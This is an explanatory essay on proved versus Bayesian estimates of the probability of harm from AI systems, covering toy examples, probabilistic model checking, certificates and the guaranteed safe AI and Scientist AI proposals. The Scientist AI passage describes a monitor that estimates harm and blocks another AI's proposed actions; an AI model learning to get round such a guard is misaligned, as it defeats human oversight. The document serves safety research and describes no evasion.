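# Proved and estimated probabilities of harm from AI systems

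## Two ways to put a number on harm

A quantitative safety argument for an AI system argues that the system is unlikely to cause harm and states how unlikely as a number. Other branches of engineering have worked with such numbers for decades. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) gave the most often quoted requirement, which is that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. This target is less extreme than it sounds, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years of flying. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could show, with the methods of their day, that a particular piece of complex software met a target of this order.

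There are two broad ways to estimate or bound the probability of harm from an AI system. The first is to write a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, including randomness, and prove that the probability of harm in that model stays below a threshold. Guaranteed safe AI, a family of research proposals, takes this approach. The second is to start from data, weigh many possible models against it, and average their predictions. This is the approach of Scientist AI, a design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. The two groups of researchers overlap, since Bengio also co-wrote the founding paper of guaranteed safe AI.

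A toy device is enough to show how both kinds of number come about and why they can disagree.

### A theorem about ten steps

The device does a job in ten steps. Each step either works or fails, and the job does harm if any step fails. The device's log covers 3,000 past steps, of which 3 failed.

Proving anything about this device requires a world model and a safety specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a world model as a mathematical account of how a system affects the outside world. A random world model assigns probabilities to outcomes instead of predicting a single one. The simplest candidate here treats the steps as independent and gives each the same failure probability, estimated from the log as 3/3,000, or 0.001. A safety specification states precisely which outcomes count as harm. For this device, harm means at least one failure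 in ten steps.

The rest is arithmetic. All ten steps work with probability 0.999¹⁰, which is 0.99004, so

probability of harm = 1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.00996.

A proved bound is a theorem of the form "in model M, the probability of harm is at most p", where M is the fitted model and p is a number such as 0.01.

An even shorter proof uses the fact that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. For ten steps that each fail with probability 0.001, that sum is 0.01. This bound is slightly looser, but it doesn't require the steps to be independent. It would still hold if one failure made the next more likely, provided that each step's overall probability of failure was still 0.001. Proofs of bounds often give up a little precision in this way so that they can rely on a weaker assumption.

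The log's only role was to supply the 0.001. More data could neither strengthen nor refute the theorem, and the proof does not show whether the actual device fails once in a thousand steps. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about proofs of software, which apply to a formal description of the product and its environment. The real product and environment may differ from that description. Mechanical engineers guard against such a mismatch by adding a safety margin, designing for more stress than they expect. Software has no equally clear notion of stress, so it is hard to say what a margin would consist of.

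### The same log and Bayes' rule

The Bayesian approach treats each possible failure rate as a theory, meaning one of several candidate world models, and uses the log to weight the theories instead of settling on 0.001.

Suppose for a moment that there are only two theories. In one the device fails at a rate of 0.001 per step, in the other at 0.002. Before looking at the log, an assessor gives each theory a weight, called its prior. Let both priors be one half. Each theory also has a likelihood, which is the probability it assigns to the data that actually turned up. Three failures in 3,000 steps are about two and a half times as probable at a rate of 0.001 as at 0.002. Bayes' rule combines the two ingredients:

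posterior weight of a theory = (its prior × its likelihood) ÷ (the sum of prior × likelihood over all theories).

The division only makes the weights add up to one. Here the posterior, the weight after accounting for the data, is about 0.72 for the lower rate and 0.28 for the higher one.

The probability that the next job does harm is 0.00996 under the lower rate and 0.0198 under the higher one. The average of these figures, weighted by the posterior probability of each rate, is about 0.0128 and is called the posterior predictive probability. It is well above the figure for the better-fitting lower rate because the higher rate still has 28 per cent of the posterior weight.

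Two theories were a convenience. A more usual choice is to allow every failure rate q between 0 and 1 and to begin with a uniform prior, which spreads the weight evenly over the whole range. The likelihood of 3 failures and 2,997 successes is then proportional to q³(1 − q)²⁹⁹⁷. This is a standard calculation in the assessment of safety-critical software, such as the protection system of a nuclear plant. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, state it for any number of past failures, past successes and future demands. For the device, the probability that the next ten steps all work is the average of (1 − q)¹⁰ over the posterior. The integrals have a closed form, most of the factors cancel, and what remains is

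probability of harm = 1 − (2998 × 2999 × 3000 × 3001) ÷ (3008 × 3009 × 3010 × 3011) ≈ 0.0132.

The same 3,000 steps support both a theorem that the probability of harm is below 0.01 and a Bayesian estimate about a third higher than the fitted estimate.

Both calculations are correct. The posterior peaks at 0.001, the rate in the fitted model, but it is skewed toward higher rates, because a rate of zero is impossible once failures have occurred, while 0.002 or even 0.003 is still compatible with three failures. This skew raises the average rate to 4/3,002, or about 0.00133. (The general formula, which goes back to Laplace in the eighteenth century, adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the log.) Ten steps at that rate give a probability of 0.0132, so the higher average explains nearly all of the gap between the two results.

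The gap depends on the size of the log. With 3,000 failures in three million steps, both methods would give 0.00996. It also depends on the prior. With a prior density proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), which favours rates very close to 0 or 1, the average posterior rate is exactly 0.001. The Bayesian figure is then 0.0099, slightly below the fitted model's, so it is not always the more cautious of the two.

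### Four questions inside "proved or estimated"

Calling 0.00996 "proved" and 0.0132 "estimated" conflates at least four separate questions, and their answers can occur in almost any combination.

The figure 0.00996 comes from a single model with a rate of 0.001, while 0.0132 is an average over infinitely many models. In Bayesian terms, using only the fitted model means putting all the weight on it, after which no further data can change that weight. This is risky with only three failures, because about 64 per cent of the posterior weight lies on rates at which the probability of harm in ten steps is above 0.01.

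**Sound or approximate computation.** A method is sound if the upper bound it reports is never below the true value in the model. Adding up ten probabilities of 0.001 is sound. Simulating 10,000 jobs in the fitted model and counting the bad ones is not, because the result could easily be 0.009 or 0.011. So a figure can be only an estimate even when it comes from a single, completely known model. Conversely, the fraction behind the 0.0132 is exact, even though it comes from a prior and data. It is a theorem that, given a uniform prior, independent steps at a constant rate, and 3 failures in 3,000 steps, the posterior predictive probability of harm is that fraction. A proof checker could verify this as readily as the earlier theorem, which was about a model. The exact calculation is feasible here because the example is small. When the theories are as rich as computer programs, nobody can add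 up all the terms, so the probability has to be approximated.

**Upper limit or best guess.** "At most 0.01" is an upper limit. The posterior predictive probability is an average, and the device may well be worse, since about 43 per cent of the posterior weight lies on failure rates that give more than 0.0132. Limits can also be proved for Bayesian figures. Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who cannot justify a complete prior and will commit only to how much weight belongs in each of a few ranges of failure rate. Of the many priors that fit this commitment, Salako and Muhammad's theorem identifies the one that gives the lowest predictive probability of failure-free operation, and hence the highest probability of harm.

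The effect can be large. In one of their worked cases, the three ranges between zero and one are divided at one in a million and one in ten thousand, and each range receives the weight that a uniform prior would give it. Applied to the device's log, the theorem then puts the worst-case probability of harm at about 0.10, roughly eight times the figure for the uniform prior itself. The prior that produces this result puts nearly all its weight on a rate near 0.011 and none near 0.001. A device with a rate of 0.011 would be expected to fail some 34 times in 3,000 steps, so it fits the log poorly. The alternative that this prior allows, a device that fails once in a million steps, makes the log some 300 times more probable. But that alternative starts with only about one ten-thousandth of the prior weight, so it ends up with about 3 per cent of the posterior weight, and the rest stays on the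 higher rate.

The same caution requires much more testing. Suppose an assessor wants a probability of about 0.99 that a program will handle its next 46 demands. With the full uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. With only the three ranges fixed, the assessor needs 46,861, by Salako and Muhammad's theorem. The result is a proved limit on a degree of belief, so neither "proved" nor "estimated" fully describes it.

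**Assumptions.** Both device figures assume that the failure rate is constant and that future steps will resemble the recorded ones. Their exact values also assume that steps are independent. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly changed conservative figures of this kind. The Bayesian figure also needs a prior, and it depends more on that prior the rarer the harm is. Littlewood and Strigini considered a program that runs for 1,000 hours of testing without failure. An assessor can claim a median time to failure of a million hours on that evidence only if they already believed it was roughly that long before the test. The single-model figure needs no prior, but it makes a stronger assumption, that the rate is exactly 0.001.

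### Chance and degree of belief

The two numbers are also different kinds of probability. In the fitted model, 0.00996 is a chance. If the device works as the model describes, then over a great many jobs about one in a hundred will go wrong, whatever anyone believes. The 0.0132 is a degree of belief. The calculation assumes that the device has one fixed failure rate, and the spread of the posterior measures the assessor's uncertainty about that rate.

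Most philosophers distinguish an event's physical probability from a person's degree of belief that it will happen, according to the encyclopedia entry *Probability and Chance*. The entry gives the example that believing a hurricane has a high physical probability is different from expecting the hurricane. Getting from the first to the second requires a principle, and the usual candidate is David Lewis's Principal Principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* sets out formally. Under this principle, someone who knows that the chance of an event is x, and has no better information about how things will turn out, should believe in the event to degree x.

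The difficulty is that the assessor does not know the device's chance of harm and has only a record of three failures in 3,000 steps. An assessor who knew that the chance was 0.00996 ought to adopt that number as a degree of belief, and the Bayesian average would add nothing. Structural engineers have the same problem with wind. The gusts on a building are a matter of chance, but engineers model them from historical records, so their model of that chance is itself uncertain, as Li observes in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*.

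A proved bound can still inform a degree of belief if someone adds a judgement about the model. Dalrymple and colleagues explain how in a footnote. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then anyone with a proof that the system meets its specification in the model should believe, to degree at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, that it will do so in reality. To apply the same reasoning to the device, suppose an assessor is 99 per cent sure of the fitted model and, to be safe, counts harm as certain if the model is wrong. The assessor's degree of belief in harm is then at most 0.99 × 0.00996 + 0.01, or about 0.02. This is about twice the proved figure, and further proof inside the model cannot reduce the 0.01 that comes from doubt about the model.

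Doubt about whether the model is correct is a serious problem for harms that must be much rarer than one in a hundred. A theorem can easily put the chance of harm within a model at one in a billion, but it is much harder to imagine being that sure of the model itself.

### The two proposals

Both proposals for AI would have to do this arithmetic with world models far larger than one failure rate. Guaranteed safe AI requires an explicit world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification in the model. Scientist AI would use a neural network trained to approximate posterior probabilities, including the probability that an action proposed by another AI system leads to harm. It would block the action if that probability were too high.

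The Bayesian proposal also has a place for proof. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, an essay of February 2024, Bengio began with the rule that an action should be rejected if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it will cause major harm. Hypotheses here are theories in the sense used above, and a plausible one has a high posterior weight. In practice, one would search for a hypothesis whose joint probability with harm, given the action, its context and the data, exceeds a threshold. A neural network could sample hypotheses that predict harm, and if a long search found none above the threshold, that would give some confidence that none exists. "Even better", Bengio wrote, would be for a network to construct a mathematical proof that there is no such hypothesis. He meant a branch-and-bound certificate, which divides the space of possibilities into regions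 and establishes a limit for each, an approach he credited to his collaborator David Dalrymple, first author on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Such a proof would replace the sampling but would not change the posterior. It would rule out the possibility that the search had simply failed to find a harmful hypothesis. But both the proof and the search would miss a true hypothesis if the network had wrongly given it almost no weight.

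## A bound proved for a fully specified random system

Each step of the ten-step device fails with the same probability whatever happened before, so one line of arithmetic gives the probability of harm. In most systems, the risk at each step depends on where earlier steps have led, so a bound requires a system of equations. If the model is fully specified, including every probability, those equations can still be used to prove a theorem about harm, but computing a correct answer is harder than it seems.

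### Finite models

A Markov chain is the simplest model of this kind. It consists of a list of states and, for each state, the probabilities of moving to the others at the next step. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on earlier states.

Take a machine that runs unattended. Each second it breaks down dangerously with probability 0.0000005, and with the same probability an operator switches it off for good. Otherwise it keeps running. The chain has three states (running, harm and off), and the machine never leaves harm or off once it gets there. Write h(s) for the probability of ever reaching harm from state s. Then h(harm) = 1, h(off) = 0, and

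h(running) = 0.0000005 × 1 + 0.0000005 × 0 + 0.999999 × h(running).

The solution is 0.5, as expected from the symmetry. A larger chain has one such equation per state, which sets h(s) equal to the average of h over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

These equations can have more than one solution. For the off state, the general rule gives only h(off) = h(off), which is true for any number. Setting every value to 1 therefore also satisfies all the equations, even though the machine is harmless once it is off. The true probabilities are the smallest solution.

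A Markov decision process adds choices. In each state a controller picks one of several actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. For the worst case, the equation takes the maximum over actions:

h(s) = the largest value, over actions a, of the sum over next states s′ of P(s, a, s′) × h(s′).

An upper bound on this h holds however the controller chooses, so it covers a controller that nobody has inspected.

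Engineers write requirements on such models in probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL. The formula P≤0.01 [F harm] means the probability of eventually reaching harm is at most 0.01. The requirement on the ten-step device includes a step limit and is written P≤0.01 [F≤10 failure]. Programs called probabilistic model checkers check whether a model meets a requirement. PRISM and Storm are two of the best established.

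### When value iteration stops too early

A computer can solve the equations exactly, but the numerators and denominators of the fractions can grow very large, so most model checkers approximate. The standard method, value iteration, starts with h = 1 in the harmful states and 0 everywhere else. It then repeatedly replaces each value with the right-hand side of its equation. After k rounds, h(s) is the probability of reaching harm within k steps, so the values approach the true probabilities from below. The method usually stops when a round changes no value by more than a small amount, such as a millionth.

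For the unattended machine, the first round raises h(running) from 0 to 0.0000005. This change is less than a millionth, so the method stops and reports 0.0000005. The true value is 0.5, a million times larger. A stopping rule based on relative change does better, but it still stops at about 0.25, half the true value, after some 693,000 rounds. The change per round can be small even when the values are far from correct, because they may be moving slowly.

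The machine is an extreme case, but real tools have made the same kind of error. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, ran PRISM and Storm on a small decision process in which the true probability of reaching a certain state was 0.75. Both tools used value iteration by default at the time. With the precision set to a millionth, both returned 0.7248. Tightening the precision a hundredfold gave 0.7497, which was still off by about 30,000 times the stated precision. Value iteration approaches the answer from below, so stopping early understates the probability, which is dangerous if the state is a harmful one.

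Such errors seem to be uncommon. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) reports that on most case studies researchers had tried, the method converged fast enough to keep the error within the stated precision. But a user can't tell from the output whether that is true in their own case.

Haddad and Monmege proposed the first repair, interval iteration. It computes a second sequence of values that falls from 1 alongside the one that rises from 0, and the true probability always lies between them. After one round on the machine, the lower value is 0.0000005 and the upper one is 0.9999995, which shows that the probability is still almost unknown. The two values take about 13 million rounds to come within two millionths of each other, and their midpoint is then correct to within a millionth. On Quatmann and Katoen's example, both tools got the right answer after roughly 300,000 rounds.

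The downward sequence works only if the equations have a single solution, so the tool must first fix h at 0 for states from which harm is impossible. It must also merge any group of states in which a controller could cycle forever, since the upper values there might otherwise never come down.

Quatmann and Katoen found a faster method. It tracks the probability of having reached harm within k steps and the probability of still being undecided after k steps. It then uses the decided runs to limit the probability that the undecided ones reach harm. For the machine, one step is enough. Only a tiny fraction of runs are decided by then, and half of those reach harm. Since there is only one undecided state, the remaining runs must split the same way, so the upper and lower limits are both exactly 0.5.

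A tool that computes both lower and upper limits on a probability can safely check a PCTL requirement. The procedure in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) accepts a state only if every value between the two limits meets the requirement's threshold.

Rounding can also make the computed bounds wrong, even though interval iteration is mathematically sound. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds each result to the nearest number the computer can store, so an upper value can fall below the true value. One solution is to round every upper value up and every lower value down. Another is to prove properties of the program itself. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) did this in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks each logical step.

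### An answer that anyone can check

A solver can output evidence that a much simpler program can check, so the solver itself doesn't have to be verified. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) describes such certificates for finite decision processes. For an upper bound on the probability of harm, the certificate is a list x with one number between 0 and 1 per state. The checker substitutes x into the right-hand side of each equation once. If the result for every state s is at most x(s), then x(s) is an upper bound on h(s) in every state.

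The unattended machine shows the test at work. Let x be 1 for harm and 0 for off.

- If x(running) = 0.5, the right-hand side is exactly 0.5, so the bound is valid.
- If x(running) = 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.5999999. This bound is valid too, though looser.
- If x(running) = 0.0000005, the wrong answer from value iteration, the right-hand side is about 0.000001. That is larger than the claimed value, so the check fails.

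The test is sound because value iteration, started with zero in every state, never rises above x. The starting values are at most x. Raising the values on the right-hand side of an equation never lowers the result, so if the current values are at most x, the next ones are at most what the right-hand side gives for x, which is at most x by the test. The values converge to the true probabilities, which must therefore also be at most x.

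Lower bounds need more than the reversed test. A list of ones always solves the equations, so it passes that test even when harm is impossible. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a second number for each state, an upper limit on how many steps away the target can be, and a state may have a positive lower bound only if that number is finite.

The researchers built the method into Storm and tested it on 447 benchmark problems, with a limit of 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory for each. Storm solved and certified 396 of them with at least one of two algorithms, one using exact fractions and the other a modified interval iteration. Plain interval iteration with ordinary rounding produced many invalid certificates, even though it was meant to make value iteration sound. Checking certificates also exposed bugs in the researchers' own code.

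Model size is the main limit. Producing a certificate usually took under a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, but usually timed out for models with more than ten million. A separate checker, which the team proved correct in Isabelle/HOL, usually checked certificates for models with a million states within about 30 seconds.

A figure printed by a model checker is a proved bound only if the algorithm is sound, the code implements it correctly and rounding doesn't invalidate the bound. With a valid certificate, we no longer have to rely on these conditions, but we do have to trust the program that checks the certificate. We also have to trust Storm's translation of a shorter description written by a person into the list of states and probabilities, which nobody has verified.

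### A walk away from a hazard

For a system with infinitely many states, the certificate can be a formula that gives a number for any state, because the numbers can't all be written out.

A walker on a line starts ten steps from a hazard. Each move takes the walker one step away from the hazard with probability 0.6 or one step towards it with probability 0.4. The walk has no time limit, and the walker can get any distance from the hazard. What is the probability that the walker ever reaches it?

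Let V(x) = (2/3)^x, where x is the distance from the hazard. At the hazard itself V is 1, and it shrinks as the walker gets further away. One step from distance x, the expected value of V is

0.6 × (2/3)^(x+1) + 0.4 × (2/3)^(x−1) = (2/3)^x × (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/2) = (2/3)^x × (0.4 + 0.6) = (2/3)^x.

V neither rises nor falls on average, wherever the walker is, so it is a supermartingale. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. V starts at (2/3)¹⁰, about 0.0173, and rises to 1 if the walker reaches the hazard. The probability that the walker ever reaches the hazard is therefore at most 0.0173.

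The last step uses an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. If a supermartingale is never negative and starts at v, the probability that it ever reaches a level L is at most v/L. For example, a gambler who starts with £1, cannot borrow and plays only fair or unfavourable games has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever holding £100.

The proof first assumes that the gambler stops on reaching L or after a fixed number of steps n, whichever comes first. Stopping early cannot turn a fair or losing game into a winning one, so the expected final sum is at most v. The final sum is at least L if the gambler reached L and at least zero otherwise. Its expectation is therefore at least L times the probability of reaching L within n steps, so that probability is at most v/L. Because this bound holds for every n, it also holds with no time limit. The argument works for any non-negative supermartingale,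 including some built from Bayesian posterior weights.

For the walker, the bound equals the exact probability. Other functions give a weaker bound or none. With 0.8^x, the expected value after a step is 0.98 times the current one, so the condition holds, but the bound weakens to 0.107. With 0.6^x, the expected value grows by nearly 3 per cent a step, so the condition fails and the function gives no bound. Finding a good function can take ingenuity or a great deal of computing, but checking one takes a line of algebra. The condition is the same as in the test for finite models, where no number may go up, on average, after one step.

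This result depends on the probability of moving away being 0.6. If it is actually 0.55, the expected value of (2/3)^x grows by about 4 per cent a step, so the certificate is no longer valid. The probability of reaching the hazard is then (9/11)¹⁰, or 0.134, nearly eight times the proved figure. At 0.5, the walker is certain to reach the hazard.

The function (9/11)^x satisfies the condition for every probability of moving away that is at least 0.55. An engineer who knows only that the true probability is in that range can therefore still prove a bound of 0.134.

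### Neural networks as certificates

The state of a robot or an aircraft consists of a few continuous quantities, such as position, speed and angle, and V rarely has a simple formula like (2/3)^x. When a system's equations are polynomials, engineers have long searched for V among polynomial functions. More recently, they have trained neural networks to serve as V.

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to prove that a controller reaches a goal without first entering an unsafe region, with probability at least p. The proof uses a function V that is never negative, is at most 1 in every starting state, and is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state. Outside the goal, whenever V is at most 1/(1 − p), its expected value must fall by at least some fixed amount at the next step. Ville's inequality then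 limits the probability of ever entering the unsafe region to 1 − p. Because V is never negative, its expected value cannot keep falling by that amount forever, so eventually either the system reaches the goal or V exceeds 1/(1 − p). If there is no goal and the fixed amount is zero, V is a stochastic barrier function, an older tool for proving safety alone.

Training makes a network satisfy these conditions at the points it was trained on, but doesn't prove that they hold in between. So a second program, the verifier, covers the state space with a grid and uses the network's Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. If V falls at a grid point by more than it could vary within the surrounding cell, it falls everywhere in that cell. The verifier also divides the random noise into cells and takes the worst case in each, so its estimate of the expected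 next value is never too low. Where a condition fails, the verifier sends the point back for more training or makes the grid finer. Once it accepts the network, the bound is proved for the model, even though the network was found by trial and error.

Žikelić and colleagues proved success probabilities of 93.3 per cent for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1 per cent for an inverted pendulum and 90.4 per cent for an agent steering around obstacles, all in simulation and with a limit of three hours per run. These are weak guarantees for a safety case, but stronger ones were hard to get because of how V is defined. Proving 99.9999 per cent requires V to rise from at most 1 in the starting states to at least a million in the unsafe ones. A function that steep has a very large Lipschitz constant and requires an extremely fine grid.

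In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024), Badings, Koops and colleagues trained the network to output the logarithm of V instead, so where V would rise to a million, the output rises only to about 13.8. They also found a quick way to compute tighter Lipschitz constants. Each network had three hidden layers of 128 neurons, and the experiments ran on one server with a single graphics card.

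| System | State dimensions | Highest probability proved | Average time | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9999% | 42 seconds | 10 of 10 |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 99.9999% | 175 seconds | 9 of 10 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 seconds | 10 of 10 |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 99.9999% | 137 seconds | 10 of 10 |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% | 454 seconds | 10 of 10 |
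| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% | 400 seconds | 9 of 10 |
| Four-dimensional test | 4 | 99.99% | within 90 minutes | 5 of 10 |

The two changes improve the results greatly. Without them, the same software needed 721 seconds to prove 80 per cent for the pendulum and could not prove even that for the harder linear layout. But the table also shows that performance worsens quickly with each added dimension. A grid with 100 points along each axis has 10,000 points in two dimensions and 100 million in four.

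The 99.9999 per cent bound applies to the controller that training produces, which may differ from the original because training adjusts the controller along with the certificate. In earlier experiments, Žikelić and colleagues tried to certify three poorly trained controllers without changing them, and failed with all three. When they let training change the controllers too, they proved bounds of 96.7 per cent for one and 80.9 per cent for another, but still could not certify the pendulum controller.

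The figure also depends on the equations of motion and the noise distribution being exactly as given. Badings and colleagues leave the effect of errors in either to future work, but the walker shows that it can be large.

### How far the methods reach

Two papers from spring 2025 independently extended probability bounds to requirements over unlimited time that go beyond reaching one region and avoiding another, such as requiring a robot to keep returning to its charger forever. They are *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) and *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025). In both papers, the automated search works with polynomials.

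Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning can supply a certificate with little extra work. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by rewarding it, and often estimates a value function, which gives the total reward to expect from each state. With a suitable reward, if a controller meets its requirement with probability 1, subtracting its value function from a constant gives a valid certificate. The theorem covers continuous systems, but the experiments used only small grid worlds, where the team could compute the value function exactly. A learned value function would be approximate, so the resulting certificate would still have to pass the check.

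The number of dimensions these methods can handle has grown more slowly. For systems that move in continuous time, *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) divides the state space into cells and trains the network directly on its worst possible violation in each cell, so a training loss of zero is a proof. The method outperformed earlier ones but reached its practical limit at around five dimensions.

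For ten dimensions, they could prove only a weaker result. They trained on randomly sampled states and showed that, with high confidence, the certificate's conditions hold everywhere except in a small part of the state space. More samples shrink that part, but nothing is guaranteed inside it, and a region that is small under random sampling could still be one the system passes through often. The result is therefore not an unqualified theorem about harm, even though every equation of the model is known.

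Other work on high-dimensional systems has a similar limitation. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) notes that a neural certificate guarantees nothing by itself, because the network only approximates the required function. One family of checks treats the certificate and controller as a black box and uses many simulated runs to show that, with high probability, the system stays safe over a limited period.

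Most methods that train a barrier function and a controller together also assume full knowledge of the system, according to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026). They need it because the condition includes the system's dynamics. Testing (2/3)^x, for example, required knowing the 0.6. When the dynamics are unknown, data from the system has to take their place in the condition, as the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes.

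## Guaranteed safe AI and its probabilistic certificates

A certificate can bound the probability of harm only after someone has supplied equations describing the system and decided what counts as harm. Guaranteed safe AI is a proposal to do all of this for AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues defined it in 2024, broadly enough to cover several existing lines of research, including Bengio's, and to allow probabilities that nobody has proved.

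### The definition in words and symbols

Definition 3.1 of the paper sets conditions on the world model, the safety specification and the verifier. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier's guarantee must be quantitative. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, be conservative.

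An appendix restates this in symbols. A policy π chooses each action, possibly at random, based on all earlier observations and actions. A world model m takes the current state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of harm. A verifier takes the same pair and returns a set of numbers that should contain the specification's value. The system qualifies if all of these numbers lie within a permissible set, such as the range from 0 to 0.2.

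The walker from the last section fits this scheme. If the engineer knows only that the probability of moving away is at least 0.55, the world model returns, for each position, every distribution that meets this condition. The bound of 0.134 holds even if the probability changes from step to step, so the verifier can return the range from 0 to 0.134. The walker qualifies because this range lies inside the permissible range.

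A set of distributions lets a modeller include several possibilities without assigning a probability to each. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour, because they doubt that any model of it could be both accurate and understandable. The model would allow a range of behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to check them all.

The symbols are more permissive than the words. According to the appendix, a verifier "computes or estimates" the specification's value, with no condition on how accurate the estimate must be. The symbols also don't require m to resemble the world, a demand that appears only in the prose. And a verifier may run forever, producing better and better answers. (The paper prints the condition for this case backwards, apparently by mistake, so that the answers would get vaguer with time.)

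### Which guarantees count

Dalrymple and colleagues accept three kinds of guarantee:

- a formal proof that the system always meets its specification in the model;
- a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation;
- an estimate of an upper bound on the probability of harm, provided that the estimate converges as computing resources grow.

The estimate is meant especially for cases where nobody can find a proof or define the harm formally. A proof that the system never violates its specification is a sound bound of zero on the probability of a violation, so the important distinction is between sound bounds and converging estimates.

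Convergence alone is a weak guarantee. Value iteration converges to the correct answer for the unattended machine, but it stopped at an estimate of 0.0000005 when the true probability of harm was 0.5. The paper ranks verifiers from Level 0 to Level 10 by the strength of their guarantees, and the methods from the last section roughly illustrate the upper levels.

| Level | What the verifier provides | Closest case for the unattended machine |
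|---|---|---|
| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every case if it ran forever | Value iteration, whose error at any given moment is unknown |
| 8 | Convergence, plus a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time | Tracking the share of runs still undecided after k steps |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure | The upper value in interval iteration |
| 10 | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read and check | Substituting 0.5 into the machine's one equation |

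Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing. Level 7 is Level 6 plus a search for the cases most likely to go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need Level 8, 9 or 10, so an estimate at Level 6 can satisfy their definition but fall short of that standard. The step from Level 8 to Level 9 can be small, because a verifier that computes exactly how much it has left uncovered can count all of it as harm and report a sound bound. They consider Level 9 sufficient for formal proofs, because people can rely on a checking program of only a few hundred lines.

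A separate scale ranks world models. At Level 1, the model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. At Level 2, a machine-learned system generates candidate models of cause and effect, and people can test whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed. At Level 3, human experts have fully audited the model or distribution of models, which machine learning may have helped to write. At Level 4, a proof shows that the model is a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics, meaning that it covers everything that is possible under those laws.

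Dalrymple and colleagues place Bengio's approach at Level 2 on this scale, or at Level 4 if the model passes additional checks. It fits Level 6 on the verifier scale because the inference should improve with more computing. They cite a convergence result for one family of sampling methods, sequential Monte Carlo, but say only that convergence to the true posterior "is expected" for a neural network that grows larger or trains for longer.

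Even a perfectly converged estimate would only equal the posterior probability. With unlimited computing, the Bayesian calculation for the ten-step device still gives 0.0132, whatever the device's actual failure rate. Bengio's proposed search for plausible theories that predict harm would move the verifier towards Level 7. A proof that no such theory exists could bring it to Level 9, but still only relative to the posterior.

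### What an error in the model costs

The levels rank a proof and the model it depends on separately, but a safety argument has to combine the two. The footnote by Dalrymple and colleagues combines them using the figure (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is an upper bound on the probability that the model is wrong at each of n steps.

The reasoning multiplies one step at a time. The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. Given that, it is right at the second step with probability at least 1 − ε, and so on. If it is right at all n steps, the proof applies to what actually happened. For ε = 0.0001 and n = 1,000,

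(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905.

A policy that is certain to be safe in the model could still have a 9.5 per cent chance of violating its specification in reality, even if the model is right 9,999 times in 10,000.

The multiplication is valid only if ε limits the probability of an error at each step given that the model has been right so far. If ε limits only the overall probability of an error at each step, the errors might never occur together, so their probabilities could add up to nε. The guarantee then weakens slightly to 1 − nε, or 0.9.

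A model that predicts a single outcome is wrong if a different one occurs. But a model that gives a 0.6 probability of moving away from a hazard is not wrong just because the walker moves towards it. For models that predict probabilities, ε can instead limit the distance between the model's probability distribution and the world's. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If the real probability of moving away is 0.55, the distance is 0.05.

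This distance leads to a similar bound. Suppose two walkers are side by side, one following the model and the other following the world. At each step, a computer draws a single random number between 0 and 1 for both of them. If the number is below 0.55, both move away from the hazard, and if it is above 0.6, both move towards it. They move in different directions only if the number falls in between, which happens with probability 0.05. The same construction works for any two distributions whose distance is at most ε, so that the next states match with probability at least 1 − ε.

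Now start the model and the world in the same state, under the same policy. As long as they agree, they have a probability of at least 1 − ε of agreeing after the next step, so they agree for all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If they never part, either both runs end in harm or neither does. Therefore

probability of harm in the world ≤ probability of harm in the model + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

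The footnote's result covers the case where the probability of harm in the model is zero. If the proof gives 0.01 instead, then for ε = 0.0001 and n = 1,000 the limit on the probability of real harm is about 0.105. The term added to the model's probability is never more than nε.

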